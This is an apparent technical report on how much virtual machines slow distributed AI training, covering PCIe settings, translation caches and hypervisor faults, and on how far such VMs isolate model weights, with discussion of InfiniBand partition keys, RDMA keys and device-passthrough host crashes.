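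A rough calculation shows how much the slack matters. Suppose communication took 35 of every 100 milliseconds before the overlap. Hiding 93 per cent of it leaves about 2.5 milliseconds exposed and shortens the step to 67.5 milliseconds. With enough slack, a 9 per cent throughput loss lengthens only the exposed part, and the step grows by 0.4 per cent. Without slack, all 35 milliseconds stretch, and the step grows by about 5 per cent. The published share of exposed communication is the same in both cases, so a developer would also have to measure the slack.

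### Rare delays in a large job

The discussion so far has assumed a steady loss of throughput. A VM might instead run at full speed nearly all the time but pause occasionally, for instance when the host briefly needs the processor core that the guest is using. Such pauses would barely slow a single server, but in a large job every GPU has to wait for the slowest one.

Suppose each VM has a 0.1 per cent chance of pausing in a given step, independently of the others. With 1,344 VMs, as in Azure's 2023 run, the chance that none pauses is 0.999 to the power of 1,344, or 26 per cent, so about 74 per cent of steps would contain at least one pause. With four VMs, as in IBM's all-reduce test, only 0.4 per cent would.

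If a training step takes 4 seconds and each pause lasts 100 milliseconds, a single VM loses 0.1 milliseconds per step on average, or 0.0025 per cent. The job on 1,344 VMs loses at least 74 milliseconds per step, or 1.9 per cent, if it has no slack to absorb the pauses. It could lose up to 134 milliseconds, or 3.4 per cent, if pauses in the same step delay the job one after another instead of at the same time.

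A test of average bandwidth can easily miss these pauses. If each VM pauses once per 1,000 steps and each step takes 4 seconds, a VM pauses about every 67 minutes. In a test on four VMs, one of them pauses about every 17 minutes, so a ten-second test has a 1 per cent chance of including a pause. In the job on 1,344 VMs, one of them pauses every three seconds.

Even a longer test that included a pause would barely show it in its average. If one of 1,000 all-reduces takes 140 milliseconds instead of 40, the average rises by 0.25 per cent. The test also does no training computation, so it can't show a pause that makes the processor late in starting the GPU's next calculation. A better test would run at full scale, time each training step and report the slowest steps as well as the average.

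Similar pauses have slowed real jobs for reasons unrelated to virtualisation. At ByteDance, Lin and colleagues traced some delays to Python, the language that controls the training software, which occasionally stops a program for hundreds of milliseconds to free unused memory. The processes paused at different times, and each pause held up the whole job. When the engineers made all processes pause together every 500 steps, a job with 128 data-parallel groups became 12.6 per cent faster.

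The network can cause rare delays too. *X-MoE* (2025) reports 1,000 timed runs of an all-to-all exchange on Frontier, an American supercomputer. Runs longer than 500 milliseconds became more frequent at 512 and 1,024 GPUs. The researchers suspected congestion from other jobs once the traffic left a rack, and limited their groups of experts to 256 GPUs.

At ByteDance, however, most of the lost time came from uneven computation, not rare pauses. If independent pauses dominated, larger jobs should lose more time to slow workers, but Lin and colleagues found no clear sign of this across 3,079 jobs. Unlike a bandwidth test on a few servers, the 2023 comparison also limits how much pauses can matter in VMs, because Azure's training time included any pauses on its 1,344 VMs.

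### The cost in GPU-hours

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Apertus, a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters, took roughly three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 GPUs. That total can serve as a baseline without a hypervisor, because the Alps supercomputer runs its servers on bare metal and the team used ordinary containers.

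If VMs had made the run 2 per cent longer, it would have needed another 120,000 GPU-hours and taken about two more days. At 5 per cent, it would have needed another 300,000 GPU-hours and taken four or five more days. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the extra cost would be $360,000 in the first case and $900,000 in the second.

Large jobs already lose more than this in other ways. Lin and colleagues estimate that slow workers wasted 10.4 per cent of the GPU-hours in the ByteDance jobs they analysed. They calculate waste as a share of the hours used, 1 − 1/*S*, where *S* is actual training time divided by ideal time. By the same measure, a VM that makes training 5 per cent longer wastes 4.8 per cent of the GPU-hours.

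## When is the loss large, and what causes it?

The VMs in the controlled tests lost little throughput because engineers had tuned them first. Other VMs have lost between a fifth and nine tenths of theirs. If a job spends 20 per cent of each step on exposed communication and its network falls to 22 per cent of full speed, as it did in one cluster of H100 servers, each step takes at least 72 per cent longer. The delay is greater if communication that used to overlap with computation now outlasts it. Most losses of this size come from a wrong setting or a software fault, and engineers could usually remove them once they found the cause.

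### Data that takes the wrong path

Yan met the H100 problem while testing NCCL on servers with eight GPUs and eight 400 Gb/s adapters each. Transfers reached only about 85 Gb/s, because ACS sent the traffic between each GPU and its adapter up to the root complex and back. Yan then measured GPUDirect RDMA on bare metal and in a VM, for a GPU and an adapter under the same PCIe switch:

| | ACS on, ATS off | ACS off, ATS off | ATS on |
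|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | 85 Gb/s | 390 Gb/s | 390 Gb/s |
| VM | 85 Gb/s | 85 Gb/s | 390 Gb/s |

With ACS on and ATS off, transfers are as slow on bare metal as in the VM, so the detour through the root complex slows them, not the hypervisor's software. Transfers in VMs take this detour more often because VMs need ACS.

Yan also tested more distant adapters. Without ATS, a GPU in the VM reached about 255 Gb/s through an adapter elsewhere on the same processor and about 250 Gb/s through one on the other processor, the same as on bare metal. Both figures are about three times what the VM achieved through the adapter right next to the GPU. The adjacent route is probably slower because its traffic has to enter and leave the root complex through the same port, which this hardware seems to handle badly. The link's bandwidth can't explain the difference, since a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link carries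 about 500 Gb/s in each direction.

NCCL normally uses the nearest adapter, which would be the slowest one without ATS. Using distant adapters instead would help only partly, because 250 Gb/s is only 64 per cent of 390 Gb/s, and eight GPUs doing this at once would compete for the links to and between the processors.

Bare metal can lose most of its bandwidth too. In a second set of measurements, Yan got only about 120 Gb/s between neighbours on bare metal with ACS off. The slides don't explain the difference, but they mention servers from two makers, and the talk's abstract mentions a problem with the PCIe switch and adapter firmware.

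The same detour limited the older HyV and MasQ designs to 141 Gb/s, compared with Stellar's 393 Gb/s, and slowed all-reduces on IBM's untuned VMs to about a sixth of the best speed.

GPUs in the same server can suffer a similar loss if they communicate over PCIe instead of NVLink. Pan, in *Impact of GPU Virtualization on LLM Inference Performance*, a talk from the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, compared two A100s on bare metal and in a VM. Each GPU had a PCIe connection to a different processor. NCCL's all-reduce ran at 14 GB/s on bare metal and 1.2 GB/s in the VM, although latency was similar. At those rates, an all-reduce of 1 GB takes 71 milliseconds on bare metal and 833 in the VM. (With two GPUs, algorithm bandwidth and bus bandwidth are equal, so it doesn't matter which one Pan reports.)

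Pan attributes the slowdown to missing peer-to-peer access. The GPUs in the VM couldn't read each other's memory directly, so NCCL presumably copied the data through main memory. Such a copy isn't necessarily twelve times slower, and Pan lists memory copies as a separate problem still under investigation, so the VM may have had two faults. The results are preliminary and come from a small server without NVLink. On a typical training server, the peer-to-peer fault would matter only if NVLink didn't work inside the VM.

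Some clouds deliberately accept a slower network path. *Performance analysis of mdx II* (Takahashi, Hayami and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese research cloud that uses neither passthrough nor SR-IOV, because its operators want users to be able to move their VMs to other clouds. Software on the host therefore handles every packet. The servers have 200 Gb/s Ethernet, but a single TCP stream between VMs on different servers reached only 12.9 Gb/s. Adding streams hardly helped until the researchers enabled several queues between guest and host, after which 16 streams reached 80.4 Gb/s, or 40 per cent of the link speed. By comparison, IBM's VMs, which used virtual functions, came within about 2 per cent of the limit over TCP.

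### ATS or regrouping?

Yan considered two main ways to restore the direct path between GPU and adapter: enabling ATS and regrouping the devices under the IOMMU.

Regrouping turns off ACS redirection for selected devices and puts them in one IOMMU group, which must be assigned to a single VM. This hardly restricts a training VM that uses its whole server. Regrouping also doesn't require the adapter to support ATS, and it has no translation cache that could overflow. On bare metal, turning off redirection alone restores full speed, because the adapter already has the GPU's real address.

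In a VM, the adapter has only a guest physical address. Regrouping could therefore help only if the hypervisor also gave the GPU's memory the same addresses in the guest as on the host, so that the adapter's untranslated requests carried the right address. But those requests would cross the switch without an IOMMU check, so a wrong or malicious address could reach any other device in the group.

With ATS, the VM reached 390 Gb/s, the same as bare metal, and the IOMMU still has to approve each address before the adapter uses it. Yan concluded that operators should leave ACS and the IOMMU on and enable ATS in both the root complex and the adapter. For a VM that runs code its owner doesn't fully trust, this seems clearly better than regrouping. Yan also lists a VFIO mode that works without an IOMMU, but it removes the protection, and Linux labels it unsafe.

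ATS can be hard to keep on, though. On Vela, Mohan and colleagues found that virtual functions didn't inherit the ATS setting from the physical adapter, so the team had to set it again from the hypervisor. Restarting a VM also cleared the setting if the host's IOMMU was in passthrough mode, where the host's own devices use physical addresses without translation. This mode is separate from device passthrough.

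NVIDIA traced the problem to a bug in Linux. All virtual functions of an adapter share one value for the smallest unit of memory that ATS translates. The kernel set this value only when it enabled ATS for the physical function, which it didn't do in passthrough mode. Operators can avoid the bug by making the IOMMU translate addresses for the host's devices as well. Mohan and colleagues measured no significant slowdown from this in GPU operations or GPUDirect RDMA.

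Alibaba ran into a similar conflict on one of its server models and chose the same workaround. There it did slow the host's TCP traffic, enough for a customer to complain. Lu and colleagues say they never identified the cause of the conflict. The Linux bug is a plausible explanation, since the symptoms match.

### When the translation cache overflows

Even with ATS on, throughput falls if the adapter needs more translations than its cache can hold. Lu and colleagues caused this on a ConnectX-6, a 200 Gb/s NVIDIA adapter. They opened 16 connections, each with its own GPU memory, and sent a message over each in turn, so the adapter kept returning to addresses it hadn't used for a while. They also used 4 KB pages to create the worst case.

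Throughput was about 190 Gb/s for messages of up to 2 MB. It fell to 170 Gb/s for larger messages and to about 150 Gb/s above 32 MB, a loss of 21 per cent. Average PCIe latency rose as throughput fell. For the largest messages, the IOMMU accessed memory more often, which suggests that its own cache of translations was overflowing too.

These thresholds roughly fit the size of the cache, which Alibaba's engineers estimate holds translations for tens of thousands of pages. If each connection uses one buffer as large as its message, 16 messages of 2 MB occupy 8,192 pages of 4 KB, and 16 messages of 32 MB occupy 131,072. The cache should therefore overflow somewhere between these message sizes. With 2 MB pages, the 32 MB messages would need only 256 translations, which would easily fit.

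If exposed communication takes up 20 per cent of a training step, a 21 per cent loss of throughput would lengthen the step by about 5 per cent. Most training VMs should lose less, because a job tends to reuse the same communication buffers and the host can use large pages, as IBM's did. Servers with many small VMs are at greater risk because, according to Lu and colleagues, each additional virtual device leaves less of the cache for the others.

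### Faults in running Vela

IBM built and operated Vela over about two and a half years. Mohan and colleagues describe several faults from that period that slowed or stopped jobs:

| Fault | Effect | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost interrupts | Some training steps took up to several seconds longer | Bug in the KVM hypervisor | Fixed with a patch from a newer Linux kernel |
| Rate limiter | All-reduce throughput fell by up to about 90% | New congestion control in the adapter's firmware | Fixed in later firmware |
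| Newer processor | GPUDirect RDMA failed with connection errors | Transfers ignored an agreed PCIe boundary when the IOMMU was on | Fixed with new server firmware |
| Newer processor, different server maker | All-reduce throughput was about 25% lower | Automatic negotiation of PCIe link speeds | Fixing the links at their maximum speed raised throughput by 5–25% |
| New NCCL versions | Collectives became slower in VMs | Not identified | Reported to NVIDIA; no fix described |
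| GPU reset between users | The host crashed when GPUDirect RDMA started | The reset cleared settings in the PCIe switch | Avoided with another reset method |

The lost interrupts came from a feature meant to make VMs faster. With posted interrupts, the hardware can deliver a device's signal to a running guest without switching to the hypervisor. In the older kernel on IBM's hosts, two operations could update the record of waiting signals at the same time, and one signal would overwrite the other. The guest then didn't receive the signal that data had arrived, and the training step stalled.

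At this stage, Vela's GPU servers communicated over TCP, and the adapter spread its traffic over several channels. The setting with the highest bandwidth, 11 channels, also caused the most delays. Using a single channel nearly eliminated the delays but lowered the achievable bandwidth. An engineer who tuned only for bandwidth would have chosen the worst setting for training. NCCL polls for completed RDMA transfers, so the same bug would probably have done less harm after IBM moved to GPUDirect RDMA.

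The rate limiter is the most surprising case, because IBM applied it only to the virtual function that carried the hypervisor's own management traffic. The hypervisor and the VM shared a network adapter, and the VM's throughput still dropped by up to about 90 per cent in a series of 1,000 all-reduces. Turning the limiter off improved performance greatly, even before the adapter's maker had corrected the firmware.

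Alibaba has also seen TCP traffic interfere with RDMA on a shared adapter. The adapter works through a list of rules to decide where to send each packet. In one cluster, the rules for TCP came before those for RDMA, so RDMA packets took longer to look up. Because all containers on the server shared the list, one customer's TCP connections could slow another's RDMA traffic. Lu and colleagues give no figure for the added latency.

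Virtualisation caused only some of IBM's faults. The link-speed problem might well have slowed the same servers on bare metal, but the paper has no bare-metal run to confirm this. The interrupt bug, by contrast, was in the hypervisor, and the PCIe boundary problem appeared only when the IOMMU was on. The host crash came from resetting the GPUs between VMs, which cloud providers do to protect customers. IBM's test environment hadn't reproduced the crash, and engineers first saw it in the development environment, where the team used a reset tool from NVIDIA.

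The NCCL problem is the hardest to fix permanently. PyTorch bundles its own version of NCCL, so users can change the version just by starting a different container image. Mohan and colleagues report that some of Vela's users lost performance this way with ready-made PyTorch images. The cluster operator may not notice, because nothing has changed on the host.

### Processor and memory

A VM can also slow training even when there is no network traffic. In *MaLV-OS*, Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) compared training on a bare-metal server with eight V100 GPUs, an older NVIDIA model, to training in a KVM virtual machine with direct access to the GPUs. They limited the bare-metal server to the same 64 processor cores and 256 GB of memory as the VM. Across three MLPerf workloads (image segmentation, object detection and speech recognition), training took 13 per cent longer on average in the VM. Image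 segmentation on eight GPUs took 37 per cent longer.

Bitchebe and Balmau attribute the 37 per cent to preprocessing. The image segmentation job prepares its images on the CPU before the GPUs can use them, and adding GPUs doesn't speed up this work. Suppose preprocessing takes 10 minutes on bare metal and 14 in the VM, and the GPU work takes 80 minutes on one GPU and 10 on eight. If the two stages don't overlap, the four extra minutes lengthen the job by 4 per cent on one GPU and by 20 per cent on eight.

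Large language models are much less affected by this problem because developers usually convert the text to tokens before training starts. The GPUs in the *MaLV-OS* tests were also idle much of the time. Their utilisation ranged from 18 to 62 per cent, and on average it was 27 per cent lower in the VM than on bare metal. A job that keeps its GPUs busy spends less time waiting for processor work.

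The VM may not have been well tuned either. The test description has no mention of large memory pages or of virtual processors fixed to physical cores. The VM also read its training data from a space it shared with the bare-metal system, which could have slowed file access. The 13 per cent loss is therefore a reasonable estimate for older workloads in an ordinary VM, but it is probably too high for language models in a tuned one.

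Takahashi and colleagues' tests on mdx II show how much the placement of virtual processors can matter. They gave one VM all 224 virtual processors of a server with two physical processors and no GPUs. The VM read and wrote memory at 383 GB/s, 22 per cent less than the 490 GB/s of a bare-metal server with the same processors and memory. Arithmetic was no slower on the VM, which reached 4,965 billion operations per second, compared with 4,819 billion on the bare-metal server.

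Takahashi and colleagues give one reason for the slower memory. The cloud doesn't fix virtual processors to physical cores, so the host can move a running program from one physical processor to the other. The program's data stays in the first processor's memory, and every access then must cross the link between the two processors.

On a set of scientific programs, the VM was only slightly slower than bare metal in some cases, but two programs ran at a third of bare-metal speed. The researchers attribute the slowdown to memory throughput, which was 22 per cent lower on the VM, but this can't be the whole explanation. Even a program limited entirely by memory throughput would take only 28 per cent longer, not three times as long. Differences in tuning may have contributed, because the baselines came from other machines, a Kyoto supercomputer for memory and a server tested by Intel for the scientific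 programs.

A GPU does most of its work in its own memory, so a 22 per cent loss of main-memory throughput should affect training far less than it affects these programs. The loss would matter more if data moving between the GPU and the network had to pass through main memory.

### Slow starts

Some delays occur only when a VM starts, such as the 390 seconds that Alibaba typically needed to pin 1.6 TB of memory. VMs with less memory start much faster. In a test by Lu and colleagues, start-up took 14 seconds with 32 GB of memory and 37 seconds with 160 GB, and Stellar's on-demand pinning cut both times to 9 seconds.

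GPUs with large memories cause a second delay. Each GPU makes its memory available to the processor through a window of PCIe addresses, which the VM has to set up when it starts. *VM boots slowly with large-BAR GPU Passthrough due to pci/probe.c redundancy*, an Ubuntu bug report by Augustin, found that Linux switched a device's memory access off and on for every window instead of once per device. Correcting this in the guest's kernel roughly halved the set-up time. In one test on an H100 server, the fix cut a start-up phase from two and a half minutes to one and a half. Ubuntu has released the fix.

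The window is 256 GB on a B200, so a VM with eight of these GPUs has to map 2 TB. *Virtualizing NVIDIA HGX B200 GPUs with Open Source* (Yucesoy and Satzger, 2025) reports that VMs with several B200s took minutes to start, and in extreme cases more than an hour. These delays occurred with the Ubuntu 24.04 version of QEMU, the program that runs VMs on many KVM hosts. QEMU 10.1 restored normal start-up times.

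An older QEMU can also start quickly if it doesn't map the windows directly, but the guest then reaches them through slower emulation. Yucesoy and Satzger expect this to have little effect on most AI workloads, but they don't report a network test. Because a network adapter reaches GPU memory through the same window, anyone who uses this option for distributed training should check that GPUDirect RDMA still works.

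The loss from these delays depends on how often a job has to wait for a new VM. Alibaba's jobs on 10,000 GPUs have a link failure about once every three days. Even if each failure forced the whole job to wait 390 seconds for a replacement VM, the job would lose only 0.15 per cent of its time. With ten such waits a day, it would lose 4.5 per cent. An operator can avoid most of this loss by keeping a few spare VMs running.

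### Why other tests found almost no loss

The good and bad results are mostly compatible, because the VMs were set up differently. IBM's slow and fast all-reduces ran on the same four servers, before and after tuning. Alibaba fixed its virtual processors to physical cores before comparing secure containers with ordinary ones, while mdx II lets virtual processors move between cores. Nutanix and IBM measured fast paths that already worked, while Yan and Pan set out to explain why theirs were slow.

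The workloads also differ. Language-model training runs mostly on the GPUs, which a VM with passthrough can use at nearly full speed. Image preprocessing and memory-bound simulations depend on the CPU and main memory, where virtualisation adds more overhead.

Published results are also a poor guide to how common large losses are, because companies that sell VMs have a reason to publish a test once it goes well, and few operators write about a misconfigured cluster. The largest losses are probably short-lived, because an engineer who expects 390 Gb/s will notice 85 Gb/s. A fault that affects only a few steps in a thousand is easier to miss, and so is a steady loss of 5 to 25 per cent, especially if the operator never ran the same servers on bare metal.

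### What an operator has to check

An operator who wants near-bare-metal speed has to test the whole path, since one wrong setting can undo the rest. The faults above suggest the following checks:

1. **ATS and ACS on the host.** The Linux command lspci prints both settings for each adapter and switch port. NVIDIA supplies a script that restores the ACS values after a restart.
2. **Direct access between GPUs.** NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool prints a table of which GPUs can access each other's memory. NVIDIA warns that communication can still fail when the table looks correct, often because of ACS, and offers a sample program that transfers data and checks the result.
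3. **GPUDirect RDMA in the guest.** The guest needs nvidia-peermem or DMA-BUF, and NCCL needs an accurate PCIe layout.
4. **PCIe link speeds.** AMD advises checking every device on the path between processor and network adapter, including the bridges.
5. **Processor cores and memory.** Each virtual processor should stay on one physical core, and the guest should have a correct map of which memory and GPUs are near it. In an example from NVIDIA, the VM uses 88 of the server's 96 cores, which leaves eight for the host.
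6. **Throughput of every pair.** On a server with 400 Gb/s adapters, each GPU should reach about 390 Gb/s through its own adapter. Testing all eight pairs at once can reveal a shared bottleneck that separate tests would miss.
7. **Variation over time.** A series of at least 1,000 all-reduces, with the host's normal management traffic and rate limits active, would have exposed the fault in Vela's adapter. Step times from a real training job are also needed to find delays that originate in the processor.

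The operator should repeat the performance tests after any change to the kernel, firmware, NCCL or container image. The tests should also cover the procedure for resetting GPUs between users, as IBM's host crash suggests.

### Can others reproduce the large clouds' tuning?

In the abstract of a talk on Vela's optimisations, IBM Research complains that the major clouds don't publish their changes to KVM-based hypervisors, so others can't reproduce their performance with open-source software. Yucesoy and Satzger, of the small cloud provider Ubicloud, likewise had to piece together their B200 set-up from manuals and forums.

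IBM's own results show that a company can get close to bare-metal performance without a private hypervisor. Vela uses standard servers with KVM and QEMU, and Mohan and colleagues have published their set-up instructions and communication benchmarks. NVIDIA's guide includes a complete example VM definition for a server with eight H200s. An outside team could use these to repeat most of the tuning.

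The instructions don't carry over automatically to new hardware, though. IBM's are for A100 servers with two particular generations of Intel processor, and moving from one generation to the other broke GPUDirect RDMA. On the B200, Yucesoy and Satzger found that CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, wouldn't start when the GPU appeared directly under the root complex. The B200 worked once QEMU placed it behind a virtual PCIe port. Azure's H100 VMs also have no switch above their GPUs, but there the flat layout only hides which adapter is nearest. Yucesoy and Satzger published no throughput figures, so their post shows that open-source B200 VMs can run, but not how fast they can train across servers.

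Server makers are a further obstacle. Mohan and colleagues found that these companies often don't test their AI servers with virtualisation, and that those that run such tests focus on VMware or the large clouds' own hypervisors. IBM needed help from NVIDIA, Intel and the makers of its servers and adapters to correct faults in firmware that it couldn't change itself. A developer that buys thousands of GPUs can probably get the same help, but a smaller laboratory may have to wait for a fix or choose hardware that someone else has already made to work.

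## What isolation did these virtual machines give the weights?

A cloud provider's hypervisor protects the provider and its other customers from whatever a guest runs. It does not separate a customer's code from that customer's data, because both are inside the guest. In the benchmarked training jobs, that data included the weights. The virtual machines slowed training by a few per cent and isolated each job as a whole, but they did not isolate the weights from any malicious library running in the same job.

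### Where the weights were

IBM gave each of Vela's VMs four 3.2 TB local drives, which Mohan and colleagues say jobs use for temporary checkpoints and cached data. A model the size of Granite-50B takes 100 GB at two bytes per parameter, so one VM's drives could hold more than 100 copies. Jobs also write checkpoints to a file system that many VMs share. Malicious code with administrator rights in a VM could therefore look for the weights in GPU memory, on the local drives or on the shared file system.

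Splitting a model over many GPUs gives its weights only limited protection. In fully sharded training, every GPU still receives each complete layer in turn through the all-gather. Code in a single VM could copy the layers as they arrive and have the whole model after one training step. With pipeline parallelism, a VM holds only its own layers, so an attacker would have to collect the parts from several VMs. This adds little difficulty if the malicious library runs in all of them, as it normally would.

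Cloud customers keep finished models in the same way. *Azure's ND GB200 v6 Delivers Record Performance for Inference Workloads* (Affaticati, 2025) describes a test in which each of the 18 VMs on a GB200 rack ran the language model Llama 2 70B. The published commands prepare the weights and start the server inside a single container supplied by NVIDIA. Anyone who controlled even one of the VMs could have copied the model.

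### Two ways to draw the boundary

A developer could use VMs in either of two layouts:

```
SHARED LAYOUT
  Host: hypervisor, adapter settings, network filters
    VM: training code + libraries + weights + GPUs

SPLIT LAYOUT
  VM for untrusted code: scripts, libraries, no weights
        |
        |  narrow interface that checks each request
        |
  Reviewed training software + weights + GPUs
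```

The shared layout puts one boundary around the whole job. In practice, each server runs one VM, and all the VMs run the same software. The split layout puts the boundary between the untrusted code and the weights. The draft SL5 standard uses the split layout for unreviewed experiments, confining them to machines outside the enclaves that hold the weights.

The benchmarks measure the overhead of the shared layout, because IBM's limit of about 5 per cent, Azure's 2 per cent and Alibaba's nearly identical training times all come from ordinary training jobs inside VMs.

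These figures also apply to part of the split layout. An experiment that trains its own model from scratch and never accesses the protected weights is an ordinary training job in a VM, so it should run about as fast as the benchmarked jobs. The benchmarks don't cover untrusted code that has to work with the protected weights through an interface.

How much such an interface slows training depends on how much data crosses it. Suppose an untrusted script chooses the training examples, and the reviewed software runs each step and returns only the loss, a number that measures the model's error. Four million tokens per step, at four bytes each, come to 16 MB, which a 400 Gb/s adapter can carry in about 0.3 milliseconds. If the script also needed the gradients of a 50-billion-parameter model, another 100 GB would cross the interface at every step, which would take two seconds. Sending the gradients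 would also defeat the purpose of the interface, since anyone who had the starting weights and every gradient could calculate the trained weights.

### What the shared layout protects

Suppose an attacker has gained administrator rights in one guest of a training job. The VM boundary and the network put very different obstacles in front of different targets:

| Target | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Weights in the same VM | None outside the guest |
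| Communication buffers in the job's other VMs | Few, because the guest already holds keys to them |
| Other customers' servers | Partition keys on InfiniBand, the provider's rules on Ethernet |
| The host's memory | The IOMMU and the hypervisor |
| The network adapter's configuration | The hypervisor, which keeps the physical function |
| A computer outside the data centre | Filters outside the guest |

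On Vela, network software on the host includes a firewall and controls which connections a VM may have. This obstacle matters most for protecting the weights, because code that finds them still has to get them out, and the guest can't switch off the host's firewall.

Even without a VM, a developer with the right network adapters could have much of the network protection that one offers. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes data-centre software that uses a data processing unit (DPU), a network adapter with its own processor, to separate customers' Ethernet traffic. The DPU keeps a server on the provider's administrative network until a valid configuration assigns it to a customer. For bare-metal InfiniBand servers, NVIDIA offers a setting that stops even a server's administrator from changing the adapter's protected configuration.

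### What direct device access takes away

A hypervisor that emulates a network adapter could log, inspect or drop every packet. With passthrough it can't, because it doesn't see individual messages.

IBM and Alibaba can still control which machines a guest may reach, but their hosts don't check what the guest sends to those machines. On IBM's Vela, the host's network software immediately passes the rules for RDMA traffic to the adapter, which applies them in hardware. In Alibaba's Stellar, host software handles each new connection and each memory registration.

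Operators can also centrally collect performance counters from InfiniBand devices. These counters show how much data a port has sent, but they would do little to reveal a copy of the model being sent to another server in the same group. A 400 Gb/s adapter can send a 100 GB model in two seconds, and the training job itself may send that much every few steps.

ATS weakens a different check, the IOMMU's control of traffic between devices. Mohan and colleagues describe ATS as a workaround to a security requirement. The PCIe switch forwards any request that the adapter marks as translated, so a faulty or tampered adapter could mark a request for any address and reach memory belonging to the host or another VM.

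A malicious guest shouldn't be able to do this by itself, because it controls only its virtual function, while the adapter's hardware and firmware apply the mark. The attacker would have to exploit a flaw in the adapter or tamper with it before or after delivery. With ATS on, the operator therefore has to trust the adapter's firmware as well as the hypervisor and the IOMMU.

Lu and colleagues' Stellar relies on its adapter even more, because the adapter marks GPU addresses as translated without using the IOMMU to translate them. The IOMMU also can't distinguish one guest's requests from another's, since Stellar's virtual devices share one PCIe identity. This reliance matters most on servers with many small VMs. A training VM that fills the server has no neighbours to be isolated from, though a faulty adapter could still expose the host.

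### A guest that could crash its host

Mohan and colleagues found that they could use a passed-through GPU to crash Vela's hypervisor from inside a VM. They confirmed that network adapters and NVMe drives (fast local disks) carried the same kind of risk, and a university group reproduced the behaviour on a separate research cloud. The IOMMU checks the memory addresses a device uses, but it doesn't prevent these crashes because a guest with direct access can affect the device in other ways.

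Rajapaksha, Koteshwara and colleagues (2025) gave a longer list of ten failures, in four kinds of device, in *VFIO*, a talk to Linux kernel developers. Eight were triggered from VMs and two on bare-metal servers. Of the eight, six took down the host and two made only the device unusable. The team had seen failures only with physical functions and said that virtual functions needed further study. Training VMs usually get whole GPUs but only virtual functions of their network adapters, so the known risk applies more clearly to the GPUs.

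IBM's team also found a partial defence, which is to have the software that runs KVM's VMs present the older of two virtual hardware models to the guest. But the older model lacks features that clouds want, such as virtual PCIe switches, Secure Boot (which checks the software that starts the guest) and confidential computing (which protects a guest's memory from the host). Mohan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and functionality.

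Someone who wants to protect weights also has to trade one kind of security for another. The older model makes it harder for the guest to attack the host, but choosing it means giving up a feature that protects the guest from the host. It may also reduce speed, because virtual PCIe switches are one way to show NCCL which adapter is nearest to each GPU. IBM's paper has no training results for the older model.

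The team has since worked on a fix that keeps the newer model. In April 2025, Rajapaksha's *[RFC PATCH 0/2] vfio/pci* proposed a change to Linux that would let the host block the kind of device access behind seven of the eight VM failures. The abstract of a related IBM paper, *From Device Passthrough to Host Passout*, reports that such filtering can block unsafe operations while the device keeps working, and concludes that hardware isolation alone isn't enough to guarantee reliability.

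Linux had not adopted the patch by December 2025, when the team was still asking kernel developers how to proceed. Franke (2025), who gave the talk, proposed a more precise version for the longer term, in which Linux would check the guest's requests against a list of safe accesses for each device. Gunthorpe (2025), a kernel developer who replied to the original patch, thought that one of the reported errors looked like a defect in the device, and that a device meant for virtualisation needs hardware that fully contains its own errors.

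These failures can crash a host, but none of the researchers' reports describes a guest reading the host's memory. The researchers present the failures as a threat to reliability and availability. Crashing a host would stop the training job and attract attention, which someone trying to steal weights quietly would want to avoid. But Gunthorpe asked what other mistakes a device might contain if its maker got this wrong. The worry is reasonable because the same devices have to enforce much of the isolation that protects memory.

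### What still limits a guest

The IOMMU confines a guest's devices to the memory listed in that guest's table. In the shared layout, the table includes the memory that holds the weights, so the IOMMU protects everyone else's memory from those devices but not the developer's weights. Network limits are more useful because an operator can place them around a smaller group of machines.

On InfiniBand, the main limit is the partition key, a 16-bit number in every ordinary data packet. Fifteen bits identify a partition, which is a group of ports that may communicate, and the remaining bit shows whether the sending port is a full or limited member. The receiving adapter compares the key with its own table and discards the packet unless the partition matches and at least one of the two ports is a full member. Switches can make the same check.

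According to NVIDIA's guide, a server can't choose its own partition. The subnet manager, a program that configures the whole InfiniBand network, fills in each port's partition table, and applications can only use the entries already there. If the main training job and unreviewed experiments were in different partitions, an attacker with administrator rights in an experiment's VM couldn't send RDMA traffic to the main job.

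Limited membership allows finer divisions within a partition. If a storage server is the only full member, the other members can reach it but not each other. This doesn't work for servers in the same training job, because their GPUs have to exchange gradients. A partition can separate a job from other jobs, but it can't stop a compromised server in the job from communicating with the job's other servers.

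According to Microsoft's *Setup InfiniBand*, Azure similarly isolates VMs in different scale sets (groups of VMs) from each other, even in the same cluster. Microsoft's *Set up Message Passing Interface for HPC* mentions partition keys as a means of isolation on Azure VMs. Microsoft says a scale set is usually limited to 300 VMs, so its 1,344-VM benchmark run in 2023 presumably needed a special arrangement.

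Partition keys are access tokens and don't encrypt anything, so they offer no protection against someone who controls a switch or can read the traffic on a cable. They also depend on the subnet manager, because an attacker who could impersonate it could rewrite the tables. Each device therefore has a management key and ignores configuration commands that lack it. At the weakest protection level, though, a device will disclose this key on request, so the operator has to choose a stricter level. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning* makes its isolation guarantees conditional on a properly hardened subnet manager.

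A compromised adapter could also report a false identity to the subnet manager. To prevent this, NVIDIA proposes a fixed file that lists which device belongs on each switch port, and the subnet manager checks the network against it. NVIDIA has also introduced security profiles that set up partition keys and management-key protection automatically, which should make mistakes less likely.

RDMA also limits access within a partition. To let another machine use one of its buffers, a program gives that machine a remote key. The adapter stores each key in a protection domain, together with the connections that may use it. If a message arrives over a connection from another domain, the adapter drops it. According to NVIDIA, even an attacker with administrator rights on the server can't turn this check off.

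The check protects unrelated programs from each other well but gives much less protection within a training job. NCCL selects which buffers to share and sends their keys to the job's other servers. An attacker who takes over one guest gets the keys it has received and could probably read or overwrite some of the other servers' communication buffers, depending on the permissions. These buffers contain gradients and, in fully sharded training, pieces of the weights. The attacker could also use the guest's rights to share the guest's memory with another machine in the partition.

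### NVLink between virtual machines

On an eight-GPU server, NVLink traffic normally stays inside one training VM. In GB200 and GB300 racks, however, one NVLink network joins 72 GPUs. Azure divides these GPUs among 18 VMs with four GPUs each, so NVLink carries data between VMs. InfiniBand partition keys don't affect this traffic.

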